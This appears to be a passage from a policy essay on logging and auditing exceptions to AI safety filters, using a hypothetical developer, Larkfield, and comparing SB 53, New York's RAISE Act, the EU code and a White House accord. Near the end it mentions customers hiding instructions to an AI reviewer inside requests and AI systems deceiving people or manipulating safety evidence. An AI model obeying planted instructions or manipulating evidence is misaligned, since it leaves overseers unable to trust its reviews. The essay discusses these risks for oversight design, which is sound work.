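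The filter flagged 212,000 requests. It blocked 200,000, and the model answered the other 12,000 because they came from exempt organisations. These exception events made up 0.03% of all requests but 5.7% of flagged ones. The 5.7% figure is more useful, since nobody needs an exemption for a request that the filter would have allowed.

Larkfield's software did not automatically end access when an exemption expired, so reviewers compared the expiry dates with the list of accounts that could still bypass the filter. Five of the 60 exemptions had expired. Three of those customers had stopped using theirs, but the other two had generated 140 events after theirs expired. Reviewers did not need to judge the purpose of these events, because the customers no longer had permission.

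That left 11,860 events. The reviewers randomly sampled 400, reading about 31 a week because Larkfield deletes most prompts after 30 days. They found 380 were proper and 12 fell outside the customer's approved purpose. They could not judge the other eight because those customers had arranged for Larkfield to keep no data and then failed to produce the conversations themselves.

Twelve in 400 is 3%, which suggests about 360 improper events among the 11,860. Allowing for sampling error, the true number could be between about 200 and 610. If the eight unclear cases were all improper too, the estimate would rise to about 590.

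Four large customers accounted for 7,800 of the 12,000 events, so a random sample consists mostly of their events. To cover the other 56 customers, the reviewers also read up to five events from each and left the results of this additional review out of the estimate.

They then looked for unlogged exceptions by rerunning the filter on a random sample of 30,000 of the 39.5 million requests sent without an exemption. The filter flagged three requests that the model had answered and that had no log entry. All three came from an internal testing tool. An engineer with the authority to do so had switched off the filter on that tool in June.

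Larkfield had kept the tool's full history, so the reviewers ran the filter on all 90,000 requests the tool had sent that quarter and found 2,900 unlogged events. The sample contained no unlogged events from outside that tool, but there could still plausibly be up to about 4,000 of them.

### What Larkfield would publish

Larkfield would publish a short summary each quarter and give a regulator a fuller version in confidence.

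| Item | Public summary | Added in the regulator's version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the filter covered | 40 million | Figures for each product and internal tool |
| Requests the filter flagged | 212,000: 200,000 blocked, 12,000 answered under exemptions | Weekly figures, with the filter version in use |
| Organisations with working exemptions | 60, of which 5 had expired | Names, purposes, reasons and approvers |
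| Events after expiry | 140 | Which customers, and what they asked |
| New applications | 22: 14 approved, 3 refused, 2 withdrawn, 3 pending | The reason for each decision |
| Reviewed sample | 400: 380 proper, 12 improper, 8 unclear | Each verdict, with the customer and the criteria |
| Unlogged exceptions | 2,900 from one internal tool; none found elsewhere in a sample of 30,000 | Who switched off the filter, when and why |
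| Overrides of a coding agent | 500,000 blocked actions, 94% approved; 30% of sessions ran without prompts | What happened after a sample of approvals |
| Waivers | 1 of 24 requirements: a test finished 21 days late | The full reasoning and the missing evidence |
| Response | 5 expired exemptions ended, 1 other suspended | Letters to customers, and plans to fix the filter |

A reader could conclude from the summary that most exempt use was proper, since the share in the sample was between 95% and 97%, depending on how the unclear cases are counted. The reader could also see that Larkfield managed its records poorly, because 8% of the exemptions that still worked had passed their expiry dates and one tool was missing from the log. With that tool included, the model answered about 7% of the requests that the filter flagged or would have flagged.

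The summary does not rule out that someone got help with a weapon. If five of the 11,860 events had been seriously harmful, the random sample would have had about an 84% chance of missing all of them. A rival with 20,000 events is also not necessarily less careful than Larkfield, because its filter may flag more harmless requests.

The regulator could learn more than the public from the same sample. Suppose nine of the 12 improper events came from one large customer that was using its exemption for a second project. The regulator would see this and could ask why Larkfield had not noticed sooner, while the public would see only a 3% error rate and might assume occasional carelessness across the whole programme.

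### Who approves, reviews and audits

At Larkfield, a member of the safeguards team approves exemptions. The sales team may recommend a customer but not approve one, because it has an incentive to say yes. Users can approve their own agents' actions within limits the developer sets. Only the head of safety can grant a waiver, and they must tell the board before the model's release.

Someone other than the approver should review the exceptions. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) supports a similar separation. A company can partly meet the code's requirement on responsibilities by having an executive who does not also run research or products monitor risk. At Anthropic the roles overlap more. One officer approves release decisions, interprets the company's safety policy and receives reports that staff have broken it, although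 staff can also report to an executive outside that officer's team.

An outside auditor would then check the reviewers' work. Once Larkfield had published a fingerprint of the log, the auditor would choose perhaps 100 of the 400 sampled events, judge them without seeing the reviewers' verdicts, and compare the log with server and billing records.

Anthropic already commissions a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures. The review doesn't assess whether the results were good, so an auditor could confirm that someone had approved each exemption but would not judge whether the approval was wise.

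Everyone should know in advance what each finding will lead to. These responses are inferences from the older regimes:

| Finding | Response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| The exemption has expired | End access at once; the customer can apply again | Machine |
| An entry contains a clerical error | Correct it and leave access on | Reviewer |
| A customer repeatedly goes beyond its purpose | Suspend the exemption until the customer explains | Head of review |
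| A request suggests work on a weapon | Suspend immediately and investigate | Any reviewer on duty |
| Many proper exceptions have the same cause | Revise the filter | Safeguards team, with approval from someone who does not rely on exemptions |
| Someone finds an unlogged exception | Log it, correct past totals and look for similar gaps | Reviewer, who tells the auditor |

At Larkfield, 148 of the 400 sampled events concerned routine safety tests for vaccines, and all 148 were proper. This suggests that about 4,400 of the quarter's events were harmless questions about such tests. Larkfield should test whether the filter can allow these questions from everyone without also allowing dangerous ones. If it can, many customers may no longer need an exemption.

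### What developers must report now

Most reporting rules for AI concern incidents, and so does much of the research. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), for example, discusses when particular reporting designs are appropriate. But most exceptions cause no harm, so a duty to report incidents leaves most of them out.

| Rule | Force | Must developers report incidents? | Must they report exceptions? |
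|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | Yes, within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law from January 1, 2027 | Yes, within 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger to life | No, but the regulator can add reporting duties |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but helps to show compliance with the AI Act | Yes, within 2 to 15 days | In part |
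| White House accord | Voluntary | Not in published accounts | Not in published accounts |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident narrowly, as one involving death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Eleven months without biology filters would not count unless the gap led to that kind of harm.

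SB 53 affects exceptions indirectly. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A manager who waives a requirement could therefore expose the company to a penalty, unless the framework allows waivers. A company can avoid this problem by changing its framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

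This duty may not cover every safety policy a company has. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, a separate document, as voluntary. If it departed only from the voluntary policy, it might face no penalty.

Large developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers could mention in a summary that staff use models without filters, but the law does not require them to. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, so the state could receive the confidential version of an exception log through a similar channel.

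SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company follows its framework. The ban would make a published summary of exceptions more trustworthy, but it could also make lawyers wary of publishing one voluntarily. The law protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so an honest error in a sample should not lead to a penalty.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has similar definitions and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, but it offers a more direct route to exception reports. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can issue regulations that may include further reporting requirements. The office could ask for quarterly exception counts without a new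 law.

The EU code comes closest to requiring a record of exceptions. A company that has signed it must assess at least once a year how well it followed its own safety framework, including "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence". It must do so sooner if it has good reason to think its safeguards have become much less effective, so a gap like Anthropic's should trigger an early assessment. The measure requiring this assessment does not oblige the company to send it to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. But the office can ask for records of key safety decisions, which might reveal the same departures.

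A company must disclose some exceptions to the AI Office in the report it provides for each model. If the company departs from one of the code's listed security measures, it must explain how its alternative achieves the same aim. It must also describe how safeguards differ between versions of a model. A trusted-access version with weaker filters would therefore appear in the report, but the number of customers using it might not.

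The code also generally requires companies to give independent testers access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The log of a company that follows the code should therefore show some exemptions for testers, and a total of zero would be a reason to ask questions.

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the findings. None of these layers requires reporting exceptions or incidents to the public or the government.

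The accord could still lead to exception logs. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by January 31, 2027. Those standards could require companies to log each time someone switches a control off. Auditors judging whether the controls work would need that log, because even a well-designed filter has no effect on traffic that bypasses it. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

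The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the accord's measures into law. To cover exceptions, a bill in Congress would have to require exception reports or let a regulator ask for them. Copying the four layers would not be enough, even with an added duty to report incidents.

### Objections to the log

A log could help attackers by showing them where safeguards are weak. If Larkfield named its 60 exempt customers, attackers would know whose API keys were worth stealing. The public version therefore gives only totals, which are of little use to an attacker. Larkfield could also delay publishing details of a gap like the testing tool until it had closed it.

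The full log would still be valuable to a thief, and giving a regulator a copy would create a second place to steal it from. Larkfield could instead let the regulator's staff read the most sensitive entries at its own offices. When it redacts the public version, it could follow SB 53, which requires a developer to describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted original for five years.

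People who do defensive research might give up on exemptions if they had to explain themselves to an auditor. For example, a security researcher may not want anyone else to read about an unpatched software flaw. The steep fall in the FBI's searches for information about Americans suggests that this risk is real.

Larkfield could reduce the burden by asking for a reason once per project instead of once per request, and by not suspending anyone for a clerical error. Reviewers could confirm that a researcher had the owner's permission to test the software, and leave the flaw itself out of the log. Larkfield should also ask the applicants who withdrew why. If many of them blamed the log, it would be stopping useful work, and Larkfield would have to decide whether the extra scrutiny was worth losing that work.

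The log would fit easily on a phone. At 512 bytes per entry, the size Bindschaedler and colleagues measured for a tamper-evident log, recording all 500,000 exempt requests would take about 256 megabytes. Review would require more resources than storage. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the 400 sampled events and up to 280 from smaller customers would take about 170 hours per quarter, or roughly five weeks of one person's time. A company of Larkfield's size could manage that, but it could be a burden for a small one, so a law could limit the duty to developers above SB 53's revenue threshold.

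Relabelling is harder to prevent, because developers may try to avoid whatever a log makes burdensome. Williams and Freund describe a similar problem with Anthropic's old policy in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a research blog post from the AI governance organisation GovAI. Declaring that a model had reached a danger threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it.

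Larkfield might move 20 of its exempt customers to a new product, Larkfield Bio, that has no biology filter. If those customers had produced 7,000 of the 12,000 events, the official count would fall to 5,000 even though the model was still answering the same questions. To prevent this, the log should define an event by what the model answers, whatever the product is called. Running an old version of the filter on a sample of traffic from every product, without blocking anything, would also expose the change, because the number of requests it flagged would not fall.

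A filter becomes less useful as threats change. When Larkfield replaces one, it could run the old and new versions together for a few quarters so that readers can compare the totals. Unlogged exceptions should also carry a heavier penalty than logged ones, because a company that faced the same penalty either way would have little reason to log them.

AI models will probably do much of the reviewing, since they can read every event quickly. Anthropic has already used them to search its contractors' conversations and to check one of its risk reports. It also plans to have AI analyse logs of its critical development work for signs of misconduct by people and AI systems.

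But an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the model whose answers it checks, especially if the same company trained both. A customer could also hide instructions to the reviewer in a request. In its recommendations to the industry, Anthropic says that once AI systems do much of the analysis behind a safety assessment and can deceive people well, developers should consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

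People should therefore check a random sample of what the AI reviewer passes, as well as everything it flags. Suppose the AI reads all 12,000 of Larkfield's events and flags 500, and people read those 500 and a random 300 of the other 11,500. If they find six improper events among the 300, the AI has probably missed about 230 in all. Using a reviewer model from another developer would make shared blind spots less likely, though the two developers' models might have learned from similar data. But Larkfield would have to send that developer its customers' private requests, or run a copy of the model on its own computers.
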